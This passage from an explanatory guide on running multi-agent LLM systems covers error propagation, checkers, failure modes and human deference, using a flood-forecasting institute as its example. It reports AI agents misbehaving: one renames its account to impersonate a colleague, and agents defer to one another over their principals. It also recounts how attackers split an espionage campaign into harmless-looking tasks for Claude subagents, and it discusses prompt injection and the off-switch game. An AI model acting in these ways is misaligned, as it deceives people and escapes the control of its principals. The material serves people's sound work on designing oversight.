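R_min = the smallest value, across the samples, of (new gap / starting gap)

For one starting design, the best group reached an R_min of 10.8, while six agents working alone reached between 1.1 and 3.2. For another, the best group reached 16.3, while three of the six lone agents never found a valid improvement and the others reached 3.6, 7.5 and 11.5. On a sample that the search had not used, the groups' designs still increased the gaps, by factors of 11.5 and 15.8.

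Zhang and colleagues point out that each agent in a group used fewer tokens and calculations than an agent working alone, but the group's total was probably much higher because it had many agents. A fairer comparison would set a group of 18 against the best of 18 lone agents. For the first starting design, the lone agents scored so low that a dozen more attempts would probably not have reached 10.8. For the other, one of only six lone agents reached 11.5, so the advantage of sharing is less certain.

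Agents in an 18-agent group built on each other's results, according to the group's logs. Agent j found the first improvement, an R_min of 1.3, by changing three amplitude numbers. Agent b raised it to 2.4 by adding a carefully chosen set of phase numbers. Agent a then combined the useful sets that six agents had found and ran an automatic search over all of them. The search raised R_min to 2.9, then to 8.1 when it reached the limits of the allowed range, and finally to 10.56. Most of the numerical gain came from agent a's search, but it searched over numbers that others had identified.

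Agent b's choice also depended on other agents' work. It had noticed that certain numbers raised the gap only when two directions in the design were at right angles. Agents i, j and p worked out why, and agents l, m and o tested the rule and found cases where it failed. Agents g and h had already tried the phase numbers in larger sets, but moved on after gaining less than 1 percent. Agent b realised that only a third of each set satisfied the rule and kept that third, and the gain over the starting design rose from a factor of 1.69 to 2.38.

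Large gains required changing amplitude and phase together. Agents in the group did this in 45 percent of their submitted designs, compared with less than 1 percent for lone agents, which mostly changed amplitudes. This difference is better evidence for sharing than the final scores, because it shows that agents in the group used combinations that lone agents hardly ever tried.

The group also tried 38 different search strategies in the first two hours, while two lone agents tried six between them. The group explored more widely because it had more agents, and any 18 agents might have done the same, even without sharing discoveries. The group averaged about two strategies per agent, compared with three for the lone agents.

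### When others build on a wrong result

A forum can spread a mistake as quickly as a discovery. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how likely an agent is to adopt a claim as more of its peers endorse it. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, rising little with the first endorsements and sharply with the next few. The number needed to persuade an agent depends on the claim's plausibility, the source's reliability and the agent's disposition.

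They also found that a consensus is far harder to remove than to establish. A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose each of the institute's eight agents accepts a claim if at least two of the others endorse it. Two agents post that everyone should subtract 12 centimetres from the harbour readings, and the other six accept the claim. The manager then convinces one agent that the claim is wrong, but that agent still sees seven endorsements, so it accepts the claim again. To remove the claim, she would have to convince seven agents at once, because any two that still endorse it can persuade the rest again.

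Banerjee and Moghaddas found that claims spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's contacts are also in contact with each other, than in random ones. Agents that mostly read one another's posts form such a cluster. Three of them may endorse a claim because they read the same post, and a fourth could mistake this for three separate confirmations. A forum can reduce this confusion by showing how many agents reran the result separately from how many agreed with it.

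This is also the reason to keep a library separate from the forum. Agents can post half-finished ideas on the forum freely if everyone knows that only results in the library are safe to build on. In the physics study, the program that calculated the gap did this filtering automatically, letting a design move to a more demanding test only after it had passed the one before.

Most research has no such program, and people quickly fall behind in checking results. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a research area and told them to make useful progress, with a fresh agent reviewing each result. Within weeks the agents had produced so much that the researchers expect a full review to take months. They found no major scientific error in what they had checked, but most of the output is still unconfirmed.

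Mathematics has an advantage here because a computer can check a proof step by step. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to produce a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Putting the proof into a checkable form and checking it took another 17 hours. Mathematicians still had to confirm that the statement the computer checked was the one the proof was supposed to establish.

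A library for the institute will therefore have to grow more slowly than the forum. The manager could limit entries to results that several agents want to use. The note about the moved gauge would be the first entry, since it affects three pieces of work. A setting that only one agent uses can stay on the forum.

### Sharing early or exploring apart

The more agents read each other's work, the more likely they are to pursue the same idea. Wen and colleagues tested this by running their nine agents with and without different starting directions. Each direction was a vague suggestion, such as to look inside the model for signs of what it knows or to give some training examples more weight.

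The researchers sorted every idea into one of eleven families and measured the variety with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. H is about 3.2 bits when nine agents work on nine different families and zero when they all work on the same one. Without suggestions, the agents quickly settled on a few families, such as having the model train on its own answers. Their best PGR was almost three times the human baseline, which puts it a little under 0.69, compared with 0.97 for the agents that started in different directions.

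The directions worked because they were vague. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, progress was much worse. Most of the ideas still fell into a few families, and many that sounded sensible didn't work. Agents with a fixed list had to keep going with bad ideas that a vague direction would have let them drop after a small test.

Chen and colleagues found no such benefit in August. They started 30 runs with an idea from an experienced researcher and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the results were similar. Giving the five agents in a group different human ideas didn't help either. The groups also didn't lose much by converging, even though 98 percent of their methods on sycophancy relied on the same basic technique.

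Several differences between the two studies could explain this. The August agents ran on a newer model and began by surveying published methods, so they may have needed less help finding a good direction. Their problems were also better known, and if the literature already contains an approach that works, it makes sense for all the agents to refine it. Trying varied directions is probably more useful when nobody knows which approach will succeed.

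Suppose eight directions each have an independent 20 percent chance of leading to a good forecast, regardless of which agents pursue them or how many. If eight agents each take a different direction, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83 percent. If an early post makes one direction look twice as good and all eight agents switch to it, their chance of success falls to 40 percent, even if the post is right.

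But the calculation assumes that a single direction is enough. In the physics study, the best design combined pieces from several agents, and without sharing, one agent would have had to find them all. The agents in that study posted on the board from the beginning and still tried many strategies, so early sharing doesn't always make a group converge.

The effect of sharing depends on what the agents share. A fact about the data, such as the moved gauge, should reach every agent at once, because no direction benefits from wrong readings. News of a failed attempt should too, since it steers agents away from a dead end without drawing them all to the same place. A high score is more likely to make them converge on one method, which may not deserve the attention. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard for two faults. For deception, where a lower audit score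 is better, the method at the top scored 5.7 and one near the middle scored 5.4. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in its data, the scores were 2.1 and 2.5. The audit scores differed greatly between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard but hardly at all between the middle and the top.

For the flood forecast, the manager could have the three agents start with different factors, such as wind, tides and the shape of the harbour. They would post facts, code and failures from the first hour, but she would hide the leaderboard for the first day. On the second day, one agent could try to combine the three agents' findings while the other two continued separately. None of these studies tested a delayed leaderboard, so she should test the forecast on the six storms left out of the tuning, both before and after the agents see the scores, and drop the delay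 if it doesn't help.

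## Catching errors before they spread

The harbour-road request passes through several agents before the council sees an answer. If the cleaning agent leaves an error in the readings, the forecasting agent will probably treat it as fact, and the agent that writes the report will repeat it. Testing the forecast on past storms can reveal some of these errors, but only after most of the work is done.

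### How errors add up

Suppose a job has n subtasks, and an agent gets each one wrong with probability p. A checker looks at every result and catches a share d of the errors, which the agents then correct. An error survives if an agent makes it and the checker misses it, so each subtask ends with an error with probability p(1 − d). All n subtasks end without one with probability (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ, and the chance that at least one error survives is

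1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If a job has eight subtasks, each with a 10 percent chance of error, and nobody checks them, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. A checker that catches 70 percent of errors lowers the chance per subtask to 3 percent and the overall chance to 1 − 0.97⁸, or 22 percent. To lower the overall chance to 5 percent, the checker would have to catch about 94 percent of errors.

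Multiplying the probabilities like this is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. This is often not true of agents that share a model. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents wrote short stories with no guidance on the subject, and in several runs, several of them gave their first story the same title. In another, agents played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players do best together by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the other. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

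If the eight agents always made their mistakes together, the chance of at least one error would fall from 57 to 10 percent. But any error would then affect all eight subtasks, so the average number of errors would still be 0.8. Correlated failures do the most harm when an operator relies on agents to correct each other. If three independent agents do the same subtask and decide the answer by majority vote, at least two of them are wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If they share every mistake, the vote is wrong 10 percent of the time, as often as a single agent.

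The same applies to checkers. Let m be the chance that a checker misses an error, and ρ the correlation between the misses of two equally good checkers. The chance that both miss it is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, also allows for correlated errors when calculating how much redundant checks can reduce errors. The table applies the formula above to the eight subtasks. The first checker catches 70 percent of errors, so m is 0.3.

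| Second checker | Both miss an error | At least one error survives |
|---|---|---|
| None, or one that misses exactly the same errors | 30% | 22% |
| Equally good, with a correlation of 0.5 | 19.5% | 15% |
| Independent, but catches only half of all errors | 15% | 11% |
| Equally good and independent | 9% | 7% |

A weaker second checker with different blind spots can catch more of the errors the first checker misses than a strong one with the same blind spots. But on its own, the weaker checker would miss 34 percent of errors.

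### Two meanings of error amplification

Error amplification usually means a group's error rate divided by a single agent's on the same work. But the figures people most often quote from Kim and colleagues, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a central orchestrator, are "trace-level" estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the logs.

The two measures look very different side by side. The last column below divides the average error rates from the study.

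| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Success rate | Error rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Peers | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Central orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of error rates slightly higher, at about 1.1 to 1.3. The ratio could not have reached 17.2, because the single agents failed 53.4 percent of their tasks, and a group that failed every task would have had a ratio of only 1.87.

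The formula for surviving errors gives a third quantity, the chance that a job of a certain length contains a mistake. The ratio of 4.4 to 17.2 compares amounts of extra work, so it can't show that an orchestrator catches 74 percent of errors.

The trace-level figure is also hard to interpret. Independent agents scored worst on it, although they never communicated and the same study recorded no coordination failures among them. The measure had no statistically significant overall effect on success once the equation included other features of coordination.

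The study's counts of particular errors are better evidence for checking. Independent agents left out a fact they needed at a rate of 24.1 percent, compared with 11.2 percent among peers and 8.3 percent under an orchestrator. Contradictions fell from 16.8 percent to 11.5 percent among peers and 9.1 percent under an orchestrator. Calculation errors fell less, from 23.2 to 18.3 percent in both arrangements, and rose to 26.4 percent in the hybrid. An orchestrator that compares three reports can probably see that one lacks a fact, but to see that a result is wrong it has to redo the calculation, which a program is better suited to do.

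### When a message goes missing

An orchestrator can also make a group more fragile. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran groups of agents on 100 tasks, for more than 29,000 runs in total. In 15,882 of those runs, they dropped, delayed, duplicated or damaged messages between agents without changing how the agents reasoned. In these disturbed runs, flat groups still completed 53.0 percent of their tasks, while agents in a sequence completed 3.3 percent and agents in a hierarchy completed 3.2 percent.

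Nearly all of the difference came from messages that passed results or evidence to an agent that checks them or makes the final decision. When such a message never arrived, flat groups succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the other two arrangements. When the fault affected a request for work or the result of a tool call, all three differed by less than one point.

The flat groups did better because the final agent could often get the evidence another way. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite the study in their review of coordination failures and give the same explanation. Switching to the flat arrangement rescued between 19 and 27 percent of failed cases, compared with 0.2 to 4.5 percent for switching the model.

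This is consistent with the evidence for central checking. Kim and colleagues studied mistakes in the agents' own work, which an orchestrator can spot because every result passes through it. Zhou and colleagues studied mistakes in delivery, to which an orchestrator is vulnerable for the same reason. If an orchestrator needs reports from three subagents and each message has a 5 percent chance of getting lost, it will lack at least one report 14 percent of the time. If it can also read each report from a shared store that fails independently 5 percent of the time, this falls to 0.7 percent.

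So the institute can keep its orchestrator and give it a second way to reach the evidence. This has to be separate from the first, because Zhou and colleagues found that recovering evidence failed when the same fault affected every path.

A recipient waiting for a message can notice if it never arrives, but a partial message is harder to spot. Of the failures with complete detection records, 20.7 percent gave no immediate sign of a problem, compared with 76.2 percent of those where only part of a message's content arrived. The forecasting agent could receive a readable file with five years of heights missing and run the forecast on the remaining data. Counting the rows would catch this, because the file should have 315,576, one for every hour from 1990 through 2025.

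### Fourteen ways for a group to fail

Knowing what usually goes wrong helps people and agents decide what to check. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) has the best-known list, with fourteen failure modes grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and checking. The examples here are from the institute.

| Group | Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
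| Design | Disobeying the task | An agent cleans the readings of the wrong gauge |
| Design | Disobeying its role | The forecasting agent edits the gauge file |
| Design | Repeating steps | An agent downloads the same archive over and over |
| Design | Losing the conversation history | An agent forgets which storms it has tested |
| Design | Not knowing when to stop | An agent keeps tuning a forecast that has met its target |
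| Between agents | Restarting the conversation | Two agents start again and lose what they had agreed |
| Between agents | Not asking for clarification | An agent guesses which road the council means |
| Between agents | Drifting off the task | An agent asked about floods writes about road repairs |
| Between agents | Withholding information | The cleaning agent doesn't mention the moved gauge |
| Between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | The forecasting agent reads the warning and carries on |
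| Between agents | Acting against its own reasoning | An agent decides a file is out of date, then uses it |
| Checking | Stopping too early | The orchestrator reports before the forecast is finished |
| Checking | Checking too little or not at all | Nobody compares the forecast with a past storm |
| Checking | Checking wrongly | A reviewer approves heights in centimetres as metres |

People built the list by reading logs from seven agent frameworks. According to Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, the annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

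κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who would agree half the time by chance need to agree on 94 percent of cases to score 0.88. That score is high, but it measures agreement between people. A language model labelled the full collection of 1,642 logs, and *EAIR* (2026), which re-examined 100 of them, did not treat those labels as correct. Separately, *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models acting as judges can give different reasons for a group's failure, even when given the same answer and definitions.

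The frequencies are less reliable than the list. One breakdown attributes 42 percent of failures to design, 37 percent to misalignment between agents and 21 percent to checking. But *Maat* (2026) leaves out the frequencies of individual failure modes because they changed in the latest revision of the paper. The logs also come from models such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama, as *ToMAS* (2026) notes, so newer agents may well fail in different proportions.

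Later studies have found many of the same problems. *EAIR* reported problems in 29 of its 100 logs, with at least one in each of the seven frameworks. In one common pattern, an agent's doubt disappeared in a handoff and the next agent presented the claim as established. At the institute, "the gauge may read 12 centimetres too high" would become "the gauge reads 12 centimetres too high".

The list doesn't fit every platform. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents with separate principals and private information. Three of the listed failures (repeating steps, losing the history and restarting the conversation) don't occur in that setting because they depend on a shared process. Other failures occur only when agents have separate principals, private information or separate workspaces.

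A failure mode also describes a symptom, and the same symptom can have many causes. Wang and colleagues assigned the modes to 95 failed runs, an average of 2.9 per run. "Checking wrongly" applied to 44 runs, of which 16 had begun with a poor decision, 16 with an invented fact, 6 with a garbled handoff, 4 with a misread result and 2 with a faulty task description. Telling the checker to be more careful wouldn't have been enough, because it needed the source to catch an invented fact and the original request to catch a garbled handoff.

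### Evidence that nobody uses

Wang and colleagues traced each of the 95 failures to where it began. The typical error entered 18 percent of the way through the run and showed up much later. In 68 of the runs (72 percent), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. One verifier noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

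Even in the 29 runs where an agent or tool flagged a problem, no response fully removed the error. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. In the formula above, d should therefore count only errors that the agents both catch and correct.

A simple model from Wang and colleagues, with probabilities chosen for illustration, shows the value of correcting errors. Each step has a 3 percent chance of introducing an error, and each step taken with an uncorrected error has a 5 percent chance of ruining the run for good. If agents never correct errors, about 10 percent of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25 percent chance of correcting an existing error at each step, about 60 percent survive.

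The study's figures for real runs also call for caution. It covered only failed runs, which leaves out most cases where an agent caught an error and fixed it, so the figures don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. A Claude model annotated the runs. In the 88 runs that also had a human label for where the error began, the model's choice was within one step of that label 59 percent of the time.

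In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that more of the trouble arose later. In 3,211 failed discussions, problems with correcting errors and reaching a decision outweighed isolated mistakes in the first round. Many failures appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Most of Wang and colleagues' runs were research tasks with tools, while Pitre and colleagues studied agents that answered in rounds. A group that does both kinds of work needs to check both its first findings and its decision.

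### A source that gives false reports

A checker may also have to decide which of several agents to believe. Anthropic tested this with a listener, an agent that makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it can't observe. It relies on four scripted scouts, which each report on part of the situation. One of them gives false reports at a fixed rate. Nobody warns the listener, but the scouts' reports overlap, so the false ones eventually contradict the true ones.

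Suppose traffic moves at 30 kilometres an hour on the harbour road and 35 on the hill road. Two scouts report the harbour road's speed correctly, but a third falsely reports 60. A listener that trusts all three will average their reports to 40 and choose the harbour road, which is slower. A listener that has learned to ignore the third scout will choose the hill road.

Anthropic compared the models with both kinds of listener, and the newer models came closer to the one that learns who is lying. As the bad scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62 percent, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent.

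The test had only one bad source, so the honest scouts could expose it together. On a platform where agents run on the same model, two of them might make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other. A listener that rejects any source contradicted by two others would then reject the one that was right.

Anthropic points out that making agents more suspicious in general isn't a solution. In the hidden-profile test, groups went wrong because they gave too little weight to a fact only one member knew. A checker should therefore ask each agent for its evidence and count agents that relied on the same forum post as one source.

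### Where to put the checks

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches the three groups of failures to three places for a check: the task description, the handoffs between agents, and the conditions for calling the job complete. An early check saves the most work. If the cleaning agent's error is found right after the cleaning, only that step has to be redone, but if it is first found in the finished report, another eight hours of forecasting, comparison and writing may have to be redone too.

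For the harbour-road request, the manager could set up these checks:

| When | What to check | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | The task description matches the council's question | An agent that sees the original request |
| When the readings are ready | The file has 315,576 rows, heights in metres and the right peak for the January 2005 storm | A program |
| Before anyone subtracts 12 centimetres | Measurements hasn't already corrected the file | An agent on a different model, with the original maintenance records |
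| When the forecast is ready | It reproduces storms that nobody used for tuning | A program |
| Before the report goes out | Every figure matches its source, and the doubts are still there | An agent on a different model, then a person |

Wang and colleagues judged which controls could have reached the errors in their 95 runs. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have reached 74 percent, and a task description fixed at the start 67 percent. Rechecking beliefs against the outside world could have reached 43 percent, and a rule for stopping stalled runs 40 percent. They made these judgements from old logs and didn't rerun the tasks with the controls in place, so the percentages aren't estimates of how many failures the controls would have prevented.

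A rule that stops an agent when it is making no progress takes few resources and catches failures that a check on finished work would miss. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A limit of ten turns without progress would have ended the wait much sooner.

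### Choosing the checker's model

Checking work with a program or against an original record is usually more reliable than asking a model to check it. When the check needs judgement, a new agent running the same model can look for missing files, broken rules and unsupported figures. It should read the task and the evidence before the first agent's reasoning, because agents that share context can make the same mistakes even when they run different models.

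A different model is most useful when the likely error is a misunderstanding that copies of the first model would share, and when the result would be hard to undo. Subtracting 12 centimetres meets both conditions. If the agents misread the maintenance note in the same way, several projects would use the wrong heights and a council could act on them. But a different model isn't always better. In Kim and colleagues' tests, mixed groups under an orchestrator did worse than groups that used only the stronger model.

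The manager can measure the difference by collecting, say, 20 errors that the institute's agents made and staff later found, and giving each possible checker the uncorrected work. Suppose a checker on the agents' own model catches 14 and one on another model catches 10. If those 10 include 5 of the 6 that the first checker missed, the two together catch 19, and it makes sense to use both. If all 10 are among the first checker's 14, the second catches nothing new.

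She should mix in some correct work, because a checker that rejects everything would also catch all 20 errors. If the two checkers disagree about the gauge and the maintenance records don't settle it, somebody in Measurements has to look at the gauge, because a third model is unlikely to know more than the first two.

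## Deferring to human principals

When two checkers disagree about the harbour gauge and someone from Measurements inspects it, the agents need to know how much weight to give her answer. She might tell them to subtract the 12 centimetres, leave the readings alone or stop work. Deference means following a principal's instructions, corrections and orders to stop, and asking when they are unclear. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown from the people entitled to order it.

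### Five decisions for the operator

Before agents can defer to anyone, the operator has to decide who may instruct them, on what, whose instruction prevails, which actions need approval and who can stop the work. The institute's answers could be:

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may instruct the agents? | The operations manager, the three department heads and any staff they name. An orchestrator may instruct the subagents on its own task. |
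| On what? | The manager on tools, computing time and protected files. Each head on the department's own data and requests. |
| Who prevails? | The manager on the platform's rules. The department that owns a file on how anyone uses it. |
| Which actions need approval? | Correcting gauge readings, exceeding a computing allowance, deleting originals and sending anything outside the institute. |
| Who can stop the work? | The manager can stop anything. Each department can stop any work that uses its data. Only the manager or the department that ordered a stop can lift it. |

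Under these rules, the agents on the Public Advice job have to follow Wednesday's forum message from the head of Measurements, which told all agents to stop using the harbour gauge. The gauge belongs to her department, so her instruction applies even though she didn't give them the job. She can't cancel the report, and the agent collecting road closures can carry on.

The agents also need to know that the message really comes from her. The platform should attach the sender's login identity to each message, and agents should give no weight to text that merely claims to be from the head of Measurements.

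Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, applies the same principle to agents' claims. The paper describes a design for a group of agents that helps the staff of a nuclear power plant, but reports no experiment. An agent whose prompt calls it a specialist will sound authoritative on everything, so Hildebrandt ties authority to a claim's source, age and permissions. For example, an agent that has just queried the plant's alarms is an authority on which alarms are active, but not on what set them off.

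### What counts as an instruction

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source. In the October 2025 edition, root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Below them are OpenAI's system-level rules, then developers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines, which context can override without an explicit instruction. The agent's own earlier messages, tool results and quoted text have no authority, so an agent should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to them.

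Under Anthropic's constitution, authority depends instead on how the parties are related. An orchestrator instructs its subagents, but their reports to it are only information. The two companies agree that an orchestrator doesn't have to obey instructions in those reports. They also appear to agree that an agent doesn't have to obey another agent's forum post telling it to change tasks, because the post arrives through a tool and its writer isn't one of the agent's principals.

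They differ more on the orchestrator's own orders. Under OpenAI's rules, the software that runs the agents labels each message, and the label determines the message's authority. The orchestrator's task has a user's authority if the software delivers it as a user message, but no authority if the subagent finds the same words in a file. An operator therefore has to check how the platform delivers orders as well as what they contain.

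According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), since October 2025 a model may sometimes treat a relevant tool result as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. For example, an agent tidying a folder could follow a note there about how to name files, but not one telling it to email the files to a stranger. OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 update mentions no further change to delegation.

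This affects the order about the harbour gauge because the agents read the forum through a tool. An agent that followed the Model Spec strictly could treat the order as text without authority and keep using the gauge. The manager can prevent this by adding a line to the agents' developer instructions: "Posts in the Orders thread that the platform marks as coming from a department head are instructions about that department's data."

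OpenAI also lets a later instruction replace an earlier one at the same level. That works well when one person changes their mind. With three department heads of equal rank, it would give control to whoever posted last, so the institute needs its rule about who owns which data. Even that rule won't settle every disagreement between heads who are each within their rights.

Written rules also don't guarantee that models will follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that OpenAI believes training models to work under an orchestrator helped cause its agents to defer to one another in July 2026. Anderson thinks it is now important to ask how readily an agent will drop its own task for one that a group gives it.

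The manager can test her own agents before relying on them. She could have an account with no authority post a harmless order on the forum, such as "Put the word 'tide' at the top of the next file," and count how many agents obey.

### How a limit gets lost

Suppose the head of Public Advice, when she makes the harbour-road request, tells the orchestrator not to change Measurements' original files, and not to contact the council until she has seen the figure. The orchestrator passes part of the work to the cleaning agent, which starts its own helper.

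| From | To | Instruction | Limits it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of Public Advice | Orchestrator | Estimate how often the harbour road will flood. Don't change the original files or contact the council. | Both |
| Orchestrator | Cleaning agent | Clean the harbour readings. Don't change the original files. | Original files |
| Cleaning agent | Helper | Remove the impossible readings from the harbour file. | None |

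The orchestrator had a reason to leave out the council, which has nothing to do with cleaning readings. The cleaning agent may have thought it obvious that nobody should touch the originals. But the helper can now delete readings from the original file, or write to the council's engineer about a strange reading, without disobeying its instructions.

If agents pass on a limit 95 percent of the time, it has a 0.95³, or 86 percent, chance of surviving three handoffs between agents. If a request comes with five such limits and agents forget them independently, all five have only a 46 percent chance of surviving.

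It is safer to enforce a limit through permissions, which nobody has to retell. The platform can give each new agent at most the permissions of the agent that started it:

permissions of helper ⊆ permissions of cleaning agent ⊆ permissions of orchestrator

If the orchestrator can only read the original files and can't send email, the same limits apply to the helper, even if its instructions don't mention them. But software can't enforce every limit, so an instruction such as "don't present the estimate as final" should go word for word into each task description, along with the original request.

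*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also addresses the starting of new agents. It extends a formal definition of corrigibility to agents that act over many steps. The definition requires the agent to be corrigible at each step, restricts how it may start other agents so that those are corrigible too, and limits the gradual erosion of people's control.

A subagent that doesn't know the purpose of its task can't judge whether the task is acceptable. Anderson describes how a hacking group called GTG-1002 exploited this in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to other Claude agents. Including the original request in each task description makes such attacks harder, although someone who controls the orchestrator can falsify the request.

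Approvals can also change as they are passed down to subagents. If the manager approves a trial of the 12-centimetre correction, the orchestrator might tell a subagent that she has approved the correction. The subagent should treat this as a report of an approval and check the record of what she approved before it changes anything. The record should name the version of the file, so that an approval for version 8 doesn't also cover version 9.

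### When to stop and ask

In *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026) developed guidelines for how people and agents should work together. They held a workshop with 15 specialists, then drew 481 recommendations from 93 papers and condensed everything into 27 guidelines. Ten other experts tried to use these to prevent a failure in an imagined case, such as one involving a coding assistant. After their comments, 24 guidelines remained, for agents, the people who work with them, team designers and the wider organisation.

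The workshop participants wanted an agent to consult the user when it was very uncertain, for instance when it couldn't tell whether a meal was gluten-free. But one pointed out that nobody wants an explanation for every click. The participants also wanted agents barred from making payments or modifying files. The rule about files suits a personal assistant better than a shared platform, where changing files is most of the work. There, agents can save new versions freely and ask before they delete or replace an original.

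The final group of experts found the guidelines relevant to coding and legal work but doubted some of them for a travel assistant, which people may use only once. This result is encouraging for an institute whose staff work with the same agents every day. But Yurrita and colleagues had the experts rate the guidelines' relevance and clarity, and didn't test whether teams that follow them do better work. They also discarded one of the ten responses because its quality dropped partway through.

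A simple calculation helps to decide which questions are worth asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models an agent and a person who each know something the other doesn't. Every question has a cost, c_ask. If the person decides to step in, there is a further cost, c_oversee, and a benefit, D, from the correction. With q as the chance that the person steps in, it follows that a question is worth asking when

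q(D − c_oversee) > c_ask

Suppose the cleaning agent doesn't know whether heights should be above mean sea level or the harbour floor. Its guess has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, in which case a correction would prevent 600 minutes of wasted work. Someone in Measurements would need 5 minutes to read the question and another 30 to correct a wrong guess. The expected benefit of asking is 0.2 × (600 − 30) = 114 minutes, far more than the 5 minutes needed to read the question. If the agent is equally unsure about a file name, and a correction would save 10 minutes and take 2, the expected benefit is only 1.6 minutes, so it should choose a name and mention it in its handoff.

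Agents that ask too many questions use up people's time. If each of the eight agents asks for approval 15 times a day and each request takes two minutes, the manager spends four hours a day on approvals. She will probably start approving requests without reading them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) therefore treats human oversight as a limited resource and focuses on when to use it.

Constant questions also carry less information. If an agent asks only about doubtful cases, the person can treat each question as a warning. In the contextual-bandit model, if an agent asks in good and bad cases alike, the person can't tell them apart. The person can then either let everything through, which makes the questions useless, or step in every time, which blocks good proposals along with bad ones.

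An agent with an agreed scope of work needs to ask fewer questions. In September 2025 OpenAI added a principle to the Model Spec that compares an agent to a consultant with a contract. The agent may act only within an explicit or implicit agreement with the user about permitted actions, subgoals and costs. It should also prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. The manager could let an agent run any number of forecasts within 20 hours of computing time, and require approval only beyond that.

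When an agent does ask, the person should be able to answer without reconstructing the job. The cleaning agent could write to Measurements:

"A maintenance note says the harbour gauge moved in 2019. Has anyone already corrected the file for this? If not, I propose subtracting 12 centimetres from all later readings. I'm cleaning the readings up to 2018 and won't change the later ones until you answer."

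While an agent waits for a person to answer a question, it keeps working on the parts that don't depend on the answer. It doesn't treat silence as approval. If three agents need to know the same thing, the orchestrator can ask once and put the answer in the shared store.

The institute can measure the quantities that the model leaves as symbols. The platform can record how long people take over each question and whether the answer changes the agent's plan. Agents are asking too many questions if almost no answers change their plans, and too few if staff keep finding mistakes where an agent guessed.

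### Helping people keep control

A person who joins the forum after the agents have written 200 messages needs to catch up before they can supervise. Hildebrandt recommends that the platform show them what has changed since a given time, where the agents disagree, which claims rest on current data, and what needs a human decision. Summaries should include unresolved disagreements, because a summary that leaves them out can hide doubts the person needs to consider.

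People should also be able to pause the whole group. A pause lets the head of Measurements look at the evidence and then restart the work with an instruction to one agent. Without a pause, she would have to read messages as fast as the agents write them, which Hildebrandt regards as replacing analysis with monitoring.

Hildebrandt also proposes "pass messages" for agents that have nothing to add. An agent can pass because another has already answered, because the question is outside its role or because it lacks evidence. Without a pass message, if Measurements asks whether any agent still depends on the harbour gauge and agent 6 doesn't reply, Measurements can't tell whether agent 6 has nothing to report or has crashed.

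Some experts in Yurrita and colleagues' study worried that step-by-step explanations could make people rely on agents too heavily. A request to change the gauge readings should therefore link to the maintenance record, so that the person approving it can check the evidence as well as the agent's argument.

### Why deference may not carry over to a group

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of AI agents doesn't always defer to people, even if each agent in it does. The paper extends the single-agent model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017).

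In the original model, an agent is unsure whether a person would want a certain action. It can act at once, wait for the person's decision or switch itself off. The action has value u for both of them, and switching off has value zero.

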